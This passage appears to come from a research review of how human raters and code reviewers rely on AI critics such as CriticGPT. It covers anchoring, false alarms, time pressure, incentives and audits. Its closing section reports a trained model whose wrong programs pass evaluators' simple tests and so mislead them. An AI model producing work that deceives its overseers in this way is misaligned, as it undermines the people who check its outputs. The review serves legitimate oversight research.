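McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search step, on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the rater said that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater scored "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

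The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they don't show that the critic made raters four times as likely to notice serious problems. The 24% figure comes from raters judging answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and those answers were probably worse than the average "flawless" one. The second raters in the replication had no critic to narrow down the answers.

Selection alone could produce a large part of the gap. Suppose the critic reported a problem in a quarter of the "flawless" answers, including every answer that a second rater would have marked down without help. Unaided raters would then have marked down 0.06 / 0.25 = 24% of that quarter, the same share as the assisted raters did, and reading the critiques would have changed no verdicts. If the critic reported problems in half of the answers, unaided raters would have marked down at most 12% of that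 half, and the other 12 points would have to come from the critiques. McAleese and colleagues do not state how often the critic reported a problem. No real critic selects that perfectly, so the critiques probably had some effect, but its size is unknown.

That effect may not be entirely an improvement, either. A critique can help a rater find a real problem that two people would otherwise have overlooked, but it can also persuade a rater that a sound answer is faulty. According to the paper's abstract, the critic identified "hundreds of errors", but the people who confirmed those errors could see the critic's argument when they decided. Most of the answers were also outside the field the critic was trained in, where one would expect it to make more mistakes.

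In the other 76% of cases, the critic reported a problem and the rater did not mark the answer down substantially, so raters did not treat every complaint as a reason for a much lower rating. This doesn't mean they rejected all of these reports, since many were probably nitpicks that they accepted as true but unimportant.

Two further steps would have distinguished between the explanations. Raters could have re-examined the same answers without the critiques, which would have removed the effect of selection. Experts who had not seen the critiques could then have judged whether the problems were real.

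### What has followed since 2024

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it was starting to build similar critics into its raters' labeling process. Its later published work turned to reviewing code for developers. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a successor that can search a whole project and run its code, which CriticGPT could not do. They write that CriticGPT, which Trębacz had also worked on, "was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

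It also strikes a different balance between misses and false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected value is high, which they define as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

OpenAI's team accepts that its code reviewer will miss some bugs so that developers will trust the comments it does make. For training models, the team instead relies on automated checks that try to catch as many mistakes as possible, and it considers oversensitive checks acceptable. Using a critic to help a rater combines features of both cases. The result goes into training, where missed bugs are a serious problem, but a person has to read the comments and can be misled by false ones.

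Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance "a serious risk" and describe one form of it, in which teams treat a clean review as a guarantee that code is safe, but they do not measure it. They report that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but this figure does not show how many of the changes were needed. The developers were also working on their own projects, not serving as raters.

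Few, if any, published experiments since 2024 have had paid raters judge code with and without a critic. Researchers have continued to build code critics but mostly test them without people. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures whether a model's program passes its tests after the model revises it using the critique, and how well the critic distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports that small critics raised the share of software problems that six coding agents solved by 5.6% to 16.0%. These tests are sensible for critics that give feedback to other models, but they don't measure whether a person would believe a critic's false alarms.

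*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) shows that critics have improved. It tested whether review agents could find known bugs in proposed changes to real projects. The five most important comments from the best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting the change and 64.2% of those that people had discovered only afterwards. A panel of models decided whether a comment matched a bug.

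The agent missed about 20% of the bugs that people had caught in time and about 36% of those that had slipped past them. Critics and people seem to find some of the same bugs hard to spot, so a rater and a critic are each less likely to catch a flaw that the other misses.

### Experiments with models as judges

In the later experiments that most resemble the rater's task, a model replaces the human rater. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked a model to judge whether a stronger model's answer to a problem was correct. In some conditions the judge also saw comments from a critic, a second copy of the stronger model, which could agree with the answer or dispute it. They tested three pairs of models on 976 competition programming problems and two pairs on logic puzzles.

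The critic helped in one of the three pairs on code and in both pairs on logic. Where it helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. They wrongly rejected correct answers about as often as before. One critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument between the critic and the answer's author added nothing measurable.

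Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that improved, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's comments as claims to check. In the other pairs, the critic had no real advantage and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done some checking of its own, for the three pairs on code. The figures are from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same experiments. The last column shows the gain from a full debate with a critic over a defense of the answer by its author alone, on a score that weighs correct and incorrect answers equally.

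| Judge | Checked, with the answer only | Checked, with one critique | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% | −0.2 |

In the two weaker results, the judges' checking of the code fell sharply when they received a critique, even though these judges most needed to check it. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues cannot tell whether this drop explains the weaker results or whether more capable models simply do better in general.

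Two of their examples show what checking involves. One problem asked for a tree, a structure of connected nodes, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number s. The proposed program rejected s only if it was smaller than n, the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found they worked and accepted the program, much as a developer might test two easy paths on the "/safedir" function. When there was a critic, it gave the correct minimum and a failing case. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5 and rejected the program.

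In the other example, a program gave the wrong output when n was 0, and the critic pointed this out. In its table of checks, the judge wrote that the program handled 0 separately, but the program contained no such code. The judge's verdict looked carefully verified, but it had dismissed a correct comment with high confidence and accepted a faulty program.

Human raters may also gain from a critic only when they check its comments, but these experiments can't establish that. People tire, work under deadlines and care about their pay, and models may follow a critic for reasons that don't apply to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a direct reason for caution, because people and models responded differently when both judged debates on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries.

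### The nearest evidence on people

Studies of related tasks suggest that raters could find it hard to recognise false comments. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a model, some of them with an explanation in ordinary language. An assertion is a line that states what should be true at some point in a program, for instance that a list is never empty. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

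A critic's comment is also a claim about what a program does. If raters recognised false comments no more often than these programmers recognised false assertions, they would miss about half of a critic's false alarms. CriticGPT's raters may have done better, since they had about fifty minutes, could run the code, and knew the critique might be wrong. But the experiment at least shows that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a false claim.

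Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied people who checked whether published research results could be reproduced, with or without a general AI assistant. The assistant gave them no measurable advantage, and those who had it detected fewer major errors. This suggests that help with checking can make checking worse, though a general assistant that answers questions differs from a critic that lists faults.

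A study planned for *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), a project on unnecessary changes by coding agents, will include some of the measurements that the CriticGPT experiments lack. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have labeled 80 pieces of changed code as required or unneeded. The researchers will approve or override each label and give a reason for each override. They expect that people may anchor on the suggested labels, or stay close to the first judgment they see, so they intend to publish the models' labels, the final labels and the override rate. They will review the labels themselves instead of using paid raters, and they will not label the same code without suggestions first. A low override rate could therefore mean that the models were usually right or that the researchers deferred to them.

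## What do code reviewers do when handed a machine-written review?

The developer study closest to a rater's task had professionals review other people's code, sometimes starting from a finished list of its faults. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found that developers given a review written by GPT-4 kept most of it but caught no more of the serious flaws than developers who started without one. CriticGPT's raters, by contrast, wrote more complete critiques with its help than without it. Both groups seem to have treated the supplied comments similarly. The results probably differ because CriticGPT found more flaws than its raters did, whereas GPT-4 found about as many as the developers.

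### Three kinds of review

Of the 29 participants, 28 were working as developers and one had left the profession for graduate school. They had programmed for 11 years on average. The six programs included a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. Each had a Java and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. Tufano and colleagues inserted 48 flaws across the twelve versions. About 70% of these, such as duplicated code or documentation that contradicted the code, made the programs harder to maintain, and the rest were bugs. The team left out very obvious bugs, such as those that crash the program.

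Each developer was supposed to review three programs in a code editor, where they could also run the code and its tests. For one program, they had no help. For another, the editor already showed GPT-4's comments next to the lines they referred to. For the third, it showed a review that covered every inserted flaw. The researchers had written this review and used ChatGPT to rephrase it, but they told the developers that it was generated automatically.

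Developers could keep, edit or delete the supplied comments and add their own. A supplied comment therefore stayed in the final review unless the developer removed it, and the same was true for CriticGPT's raters. Some developers did not finish all three tasks, and the team analysed 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

| | No review supplied | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
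| Supplied issues that developers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted flaws in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised on average, but the means in the table give 81%. The higher figure may be the average of the percentages for each review, but the paper does not explain the difference.

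Developers were right to keep practically everything in the complete review. GPT-4's reviews contained more trivia. Two outside developers scored the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The inserted flaws averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments called a method's logic sound and suggested that it might benefit from more explanation. GPT-4 also missed that a function converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The two judges agreed only loosely, and they scored how serious the issues were, not whether they were real. The experiment is therefore more useful for studying misses than false alarms.

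The supplied reviews did not save time. Even a correct comment takes time to read and check against the code. Developers with the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote everything themselves. However, the differences in time were not statistically significant, and the team had to discard 13 of the 72 timings.

Meta had a similar experience with a tool that turns reviewers' comments into suggested fixes. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when reviewers could see the fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them too. Meta then collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) reports that developers who used GPT merged their changes more than 60% faster, but that figure covers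 the whole process up to acceptance, not only the reviewer's working time.

### Does a list stop people from looking?

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the inserted flaws on average, and developers working alone found a median of 50%. Suppose that developers with a GPT-4 review had kept all of its correct points and then searched for the remaining flaws as successfully as people did alone. They would have ended up with

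0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71,

or 71% of the flaws. In fact they ended up with 50%, which implies that they found only about 14% of the flaws that GPT-4 had missed (0.08 / 0.58). These are rough figures, because they mix means and medians.

Tufano and colleagues attribute the shortfall to anchoring, meaning that developers checked the places the list mentioned and added little from elsewhere. The lines they commented on support this explanation. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with a GPT-4 review as without one, but different developers' reviews overlapped more. On one Java program, three unaided developers together raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three developers with the GPT-4 review raised three. This is a concern for a laboratory that asks several raters to judge the same answer, because combining their judgments helps most when they make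 different mistakes.

Some of this overlap would occur without anchoring. Two developers who keep the same supplied comment mark the same lines, even if both have carefully read the whole program. The issues they added themselves are more revealing. Developers added 4.7 issues with a GPT-4 review and 5.6 with the complete review (the total minus the issues they kept), compared with 7.7 when working alone. Some drop is to be expected, since the supplied reviews already included issues that the developers would have found themselves.

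The complete review already listed the inserted flaws, which may account for the entire drop in the number of issues developers reported themselves. The programs had four inserted flaws on average. An unaided developer who found half of them reported about two, plus 5.7 other issues. Developers with the complete review added 5.6 other issues, so they evidently kept looking after they received a list. Developers with a GPT-4 review also added several issues, but hardly any of these were inserted flaws.

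The developers and GPT-4 may have found the same flaws hard to spot. If unaided developers mostly caught flaws that GPT-4 also caught, its review added little, and developers who received it could end up with 50% without having searched any less. Neither McAleese and colleagues nor Tufano and colleagues report how often people found the flaws that the model missed, with and without its review.

The sample is also small. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of finding an inserted flaw were almost identical with and without the GPT-4 review, but the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from half the odds to twice the odds. For someone who finds 50% of flaws alone, that means finding about 33% to 66% with the review. The 71% from the calculation above is just outside that range, so the developers probably fell short of what they and GPT-4 could have found by searching independently.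 Anchoring is a plausible cause, but the experiment can't separate it from shared blind spots.

### File order and other people's comments

Reviewers' attention is easy to steer even without AI. Review tools normally list changed files alphabetically, and *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's position affects whether reviewers find its bugs. The 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of five files with one bug in the first file and another in the last. For about half of them, those two files were swapped. One bug was a corner case, an unusual input that the code handled wrongly. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last, so the odds of finding it were 64% lower in last position. For the other bug, a missing "break" statement, the difference was smaller and not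 statistically significant.

The participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet when the researchers asked whether a bug's position had affected their chances of finding it, about three quarters said no. This fits Tufano's finding that a supplied review did not change developers' confidence. People whose attention has narrowed may not notice, so asking raters whether a critic influenced them is a poor way to find out.

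The effect also appears outside experiments, though it is weaker. Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and found that later files received fewer comments, even after they controlled for the size of the change and whether the file was a test. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) found that the share of files that later needed a bug fix rose from 56.7% for those in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. Position may not explain all of that modest rise, because files late in the alphabet may differ in kind, since tests tend to come last. Files with more review comments were no less likely to need a fix later, which is a reason not to use the number of comments to measure how well someone has checked the code.

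A rater who judges a single function has no list of files to work through. The order of a critic's comments might have a similar effect, but these studies did not test that.

Other people's comments can have the opposite effect to anchoring. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, gave 85 developers a change that contained two bugs of one type and one of another. About half also saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the other similar bug and to distract them from the unrelated one.

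In one version of the task, the comment was about a missing check for an empty ("null") value, which reviewers usually assume the rest of the program will prevent. Thirteen of the 21 developers who saw this comment found the second bug of the same type, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not. In the other version, the comment was about a corner case, which reviewers tend to look for anyway, and seeing it made no significant difference.

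Seeing a comment did not significantly reduce developers' chances of finding the unrelated bug. Across both versions, 27 of the 43 developers who saw a comment found it (63%), compared with 30 of the 42 who saw none (71%). The groups were small enough that a moderate loss could have gone undetected, but most of the developers clearly kept searching after reading the comment.

These results are compatible with Tufano's. A single comment about one bug looks less like a finished review than a list of nine issues does. Spadini's comment also appeared to come from a person, and participants were told to find as many bugs as possible. No one seems to have tested which of these differences matters. Spadini's result suggests that a critic's comment on a kind of flaw raters seldom think about could make them search more widely. For example, a comment about symbolic links in the "/safedir" function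 might prompt a rater to try other ways around the check.

### Why acceptance rates vary so much

In everyday use, developers accept far fewer of an AI reviewer's suggestions than Tufano's participants did. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. Of the conversations that agents started, at least 85% ended after the first comment.

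The two studies measure different decisions. Tufano's participants accepted a comment by leaving it in place. In the open-source projects, a suggestion counted as accepted only if someone changed the code accordingly and the change survived until the project accepted the pull request, so ignoring a suggestion counted as rejecting it. The agents also made more than three times as many suggestions as people did, which gave developers more to ignore. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a field study at a company, found that developers took account of 73.8% of an automatic reviewer's comments.

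The rates at which developers accept an AI's comments range from 17% to 89%, so no single figure can predict what raters will do. The design of the rater's form probably matters a great deal. If the critic's comments are already in the form, as they were for CriticGPT's raters, Tufano's experiment is the better guide. Raters who have to copy in each comment or turn it into a score themselves may accept fewer.

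### Why CriticGPT's raters improved and Tufano's developers did not

For someone who keeps all the true comments on a list and then finds some of the flaws that it missed,

share of flaws found = share on the list + share missing from the list × success rate on the missing flaws.

The table applies this to lists of different quality. It compares a reviewer who stays close to the list, and so finds only 14% of the flaws missing from it, with one who searches for those flaws as well as an unaided person would. The unaided person finds 50% in every row. The 42% row matches Tufano's GPT-4 reviews, and the 100% row matches the complete review. The other two rows are illustrations.

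| Flaws on the supplied list | Found by a reviewer who stays close to the list | Found by a reviewer who keeps searching | Found without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 65% | 50% |
| 42% | 50% | 71% | 50% |
| 70% | 74% | 85% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Reviewers who keep most of a machine-written list do worse when the list is poor, about the same when it is as good as their own work, and better when it is better than their own. Tufano's experiment shows part of this pattern, since developers kept most of both lists but gained only from the complete one.

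CriticGPT's results resemble the 70% row, although McAleese and colleagues did not measure completeness as a percentage of flaws. Raters who used CriticGPT seldom added comments, so they may have kept as close to the list they were given as Tufano's developers did and still done better than raters working alone.

An overall figure can hide overreliance, as in the study by Shi and colleagues. In the row for 70%, a reviewer who stays close to the list does far better than one without a list, but 11 points worse than one who keeps searching. The reviewer who stays close to the list also does worse on the flaws it missed than they would have alone.

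GPT-4 did no better than people in Tufano's experiment, whereas even ordinary ChatGPT caught far more inserted bugs than people did in OpenAI's. One possible reason is that the flaws in Tufano's experiment were mostly maintenance problems, which the outside judges rated as fairly serious but which a model may not single out from dozens of possible improvements. Another is that Tufano's unaided developers may have been more thorough. They reported nearly eight issues each, while McAleese and colleagues blamed their raters' poor results mainly on short reviews. A critic may therefore add little for a thorough rater even if it helps a hurried one.

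Critics have improved since then, so their lists should now beat an unaided rater more often. They can still be weak on particular kinds of flaw, and a rater who stays close to the list could do worse on those flaws than one without it. The tendency of Tufano's developers to stay close to a list may carry over to raters, even if the finding that a list brings no benefit does not.

### Should the machine's review come second?

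Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the machine's review only after they have submitted their own comments. This is meant to ensure that a person searches all of the code, with the machine's review then adding issues that person missed. The researchers did not test this, and they acknowledge that it would not save time, because reviewers would have to check the machine's comments after doing a full review themselves.

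Asking raters to go first might also fail because reviewers who have already committed to a judgment may dismiss comments that contradict it. They may also search less carefully if they know a machine will check the code next. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers who could trust an AI review to clear up many defects reviewed code at a higher level and with less concern. That may be a sensible way to divide the work in a software team, but it would defeat the purpose of asking a rater to go first.

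The most direct field evidence comes from *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), in which ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two pull requests. An AI assistant began one review with a summary of the changes and possible problems, and in the other it only answered the developer's questions. The researchers designed the second version partly in response to Tufano's finding that supplied comments draw attention away from other code.

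The developers generally preferred the assistant to go first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study recorded their opinions and behaviour, not how many defects they found, and reviewers may prefer the version that requires less searching. The silent assistant was also not quite the remedy Tufano proposed, since developers could consult it before forming their own view. Still, raters almost always judge code that is new to them, so they too may want the critic's comments first, even though they find those comments hardest to check when the code is unfamiliar.

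Another drawback of leaving people to ask for help is that they may not ask. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, had nine experienced developers try a review tool for fifteen days. Two used it regularly, five sometimes and two only once. The tool ran on models from the Llama 2 generation, and several developers complained of irrelevant or incorrect reviews, so developers might use a modern critic more.

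In open-source projects, the order in which people and AI comment on a change varies naturally. A second study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. In most reviews that an AI agent opened, the agent posted a summary of the change and a person then replied with one short comment. One person wrote that they could not reproduce the bug but that the fix looked very reasonable, and the project accepted it. People wrote a median of four comments when they commented first and an earlier kind of AI reviewer joined later, compared with two in reviews without AI.

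Nobody assigned the review order at random, so this may not show that going first makes people engage more. Agents more often went first in reviews of routine maintenance, which needs less discussion, and the two patterns involve different generations of tools. The researchers also measured warning signs about the review process rather than missed bugs. These signs were more common when AI took part, but most of the increase came from one that appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. An AI tool that reviews every change triggers this sign automatically, however well it reviews.

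No published trial seems to have randomly assigned reviewers to see a machine's review before or after writing their own and then counted the flaws they found. Laboratories are well placed to run one because they control what the rater sees and can hide the critique until the rater submits a first answer. That answer would also provide the unaided judgment needed to measure overreliance.

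## How do pay, checking and time limits affect reliance?

People tend to follow an AI's mistakes less when its output is easy to check, and more when they are in a hurry. It is less certain that paying them for correct answers helps. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles and simple online tasks, but it matters here because developers and raters work under different conditions. Conditions also varied between the main studies of code:

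| Study | Pay | Time | Could people run the code? | Who checked the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | $30 flat fee | Up to two hours | Yes | Researchers, with no effect on pay |
| Sandoval and colleagues | $50 flat fee | Two weeks | Yes | Researchers, afterwards |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 100 Australian dollars, flat fee | Two hours for two programs | Yes | Researchers, as the developers knew in advance |
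| Wen and colleagues | $1 to $9 per program, depending on accuracy | Ten minutes per program | Yes, with their own tests | Researchers, who knew the right answers |
| McAleese and colleagues, writing critiques | Paid contractors | About 50 minutes (median) | Yes | Other contractors, who rated the critiques |
| McAleese and colleagues, choosing the correct program | Paid contractors | 20 minutes | No | Researchers, who had test results |

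Developers paid a flat fee earned the same amount whether they pasted in an insecure function or spent the whole session testing it. At work, they might have to repair the function later, so these experiments probably gave them less reason to check code than their jobs do.

When CriticGPT's raters compared critiques, they had to explain their ratings in writing, and a more experienced contractor reviewed a random selection of their tasks (a median of 14% per contractor).

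### When is checking worth the effort?

Researchers have often explained overreliance as a mental shortcut that people take without thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they gain from being right, though not necessarily consciously. A simple version of this account is

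gain from checking = P(the AI is wrong) × P(the person finds the error) × value of a correct answer − cost of checking.

Suppose a critic is wrong on a fifth of tasks, checking would expose half of those errors, and a correct verdict earns the rater an extra $5. Checking then earns the rater an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $5 = $0.50 per task. A rater who could earn $60 an hour on other tasks would lose money, on average, by spending more than 30 seconds on each check.

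Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no difference on small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. On the largest mazes it reduced overreliance, because following a line and looking for a crossed wall is much less work than solving the maze. When the researchers wrote out the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong suggestions about as often as those who saw no path. In a follow-up with 15 people, the path changed color where it crossed a wall, and none of them followed a wrong suggestion.

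A critic's comments can also make checking easier. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted passage, so the rater knew where to look. For the "/safedir" function, a single test with the path "/safedir-private/keys.txt" would confirm that the check is unsafe. The comment that error messages could expose sensitive details is harder to check, because the answer depends on who will see the messages. False comments about code rarely contain an error as obvious as a maze path that goes through a wall.

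When the critic reports nothing, the rater has no claim to check and can only review the whole program. The cost-benefit account therefore predicts that raters will wrongly trust a critic's silence more often than they accept its false alarms.

### Paying for correct answers

In one of the maze experiments, 114 people solved the largest mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They followed wrong suggestions less often when the bonus was higher. The highlighted path, which made errors easier to see, had a larger effect than the higher bonus (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical models).

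Each participant experienced both rates. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge a reward by comparing it with another. A rater whose bonus never changes cannot make that comparison, so the same money might have less effect.

A much larger experiment found no consistent benefit from bonuses. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether good performance earned a bonus, whether the first three of the ten suggestions were right, and whether people who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one. Earlier studies of bonuses in paid online work, which Beck and colleagues review, also had mixed results.

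People were more likely to accept wrong figures when they had to supply the correct ones. Similarly, if a laboratory's rating form required a written reason for deleting a comment but not for keeping one, the final critiques would probably contain more false alarms. Requiring a reason in both cases would stop raters from avoiding the writing by keeping a comment.

Beck and colleagues surveyed participants about AI and automation a week before the task. Participants' attitudes predicted their performance better than age or other demographic factors did. Those skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A lab may therefore gain more by choosing its raters carefully than by adding a bonus.

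### What an audit can do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the strength of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much, appears to depend partly on accountability. No experiment seems to have varied how often someone audits raters who judge code with a critic, so the effect of CriticGPT's 14% audit rate is unknown.

If raters are penalized for a mistake only when an auditor checks the task, and auditors check 14% of tasks, the penalty has to be about seven times as large (1 / 0.14) to deter mistakes as strongly as auditing every task would. A penalty that large is possible, because a rater who fails an audit may lose future work as well as the fee for one task.

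An audit also has to catch the false comments that raters accept from the critic. An auditor who reads the same critique may believe them too. Beck and colleagues warn that when annotators have all seen the same suggestions, their agreement can overstate the quality of their work. And if auditors penalize missed flaws more than false alarms, a rater is safest keeping everything the critic wrote.

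Laboratories can avoid both problems by auditing raters on tasks with known answers. They could add a false comment to some critiques to see which raters keep it, and remove a true comment from others to see which raters still find the flaw.

### What happens under time pressure?

The most informative experiments on time pressure used logic puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, some saw it only after answering and could then change their answer, and some had no AI.

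In the main experiment, half of the 316 participants saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. They could take longer, but the timer then turned red. The researchers counted overreliance whenever someone gave the same wrong or inferior answer as the AI.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, AI's advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Overreliance, person answers first | 36% | 44% |
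| Accuracy, AI's advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy, person answers first | 79% | 76% |
| Accuracy without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Seconds per puzzle, AI's advice shown first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per puzzle, person answers first | 79 | 55 |

The timer increased overreliance by 18 points among people who saw the advice first, but their accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 15 for people without AI. Under time pressure, the AI became more useful, but people also followed more of its mistakes, so overall accuracy again did not reflect most of the overreliance. Some people who followed bad advice would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway, since the timer also made people without AI less accurate.

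In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues found a smaller increase, from 51% to 56%, that could have been due to chance. The same people worked alternately with and without a timer, and they tended to keep up the faster pace after the timer was removed. If raters do the same, relaxing a deadline may not immediately bring back careful checking.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, also found greater reliance under time pressure. Its 28 participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it. That measure covers good advice as well as bad, so the higher weight does not necessarily mean more overreliance.

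Time pressure does not always increase reliance, however. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that people who had already answered usually relied on the AI less when they had little time to reconsider. A plausible explanation for both results is that people in a hurry keep whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. A rater who opens a form already filled with a critic's comments sees the AI's answer first.

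### Having people answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

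The AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people who saw the suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three slower designs combined. People chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice, 27% with the slower designs and 49% without AI. The slower designs therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

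Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people were no more accurate with the slower designs than with immediate advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than a simple delay. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The slower designs gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to those who do not.

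The puzzle experiment is a better test of answering first, since it compared answering first directly with getting immediate advice. Without a timer, answering first made no significant difference to overreliance. With a timer, it lowered overreliance from 59% to 44% but added 14 seconds per puzzle. Employers are least willing to accept that delay when time is short, which is also when answering first helped most.

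For code, the delay could be much longer, because an independent review can take most of an hour. A quicker option would be to ask raters for a provisional score after a few minutes, then show the critique. This might protect them less than a full review, however, because they would know little about the code when they gave the score.

### When pay and effort are not enough

The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues had a strong reason to be accurate. They earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at 75% confidence and $2 if they were unsure. A wrong verdict earned them $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at full confidence.

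A student whose chance of being right was p earned an average of 1 + 8p dollars by claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p dollars by claiming 75% confidence. Full confidence therefore paid more whenever p was above one sixth, so even a student who was guessing should have claimed to be certain. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does not reward honest confidence; they wanted to discourage students from answering that they were unsure. The scheme still rewarded careful work, because at full confidence a correct verdict earned $9, while a coin toss earned $5 on average.

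The researchers also selected careful people. They hired 20 students, watched each judge ten practice programs, and kept ten of the students. They removed students whose answers looked like ChatGPT's or who wrote careless tests, such as tests with input in the wrong format. They also disabled copying on the page so that students could not easily paste the code into a chatbot.

Even so, the students accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs, compared with 29.6% of the untrained model's. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs.

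The way the students tested programs explains why their extra effort did not help. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. One of the trained model's programs passed all four of a student's tests, and the student rated it as certainly correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

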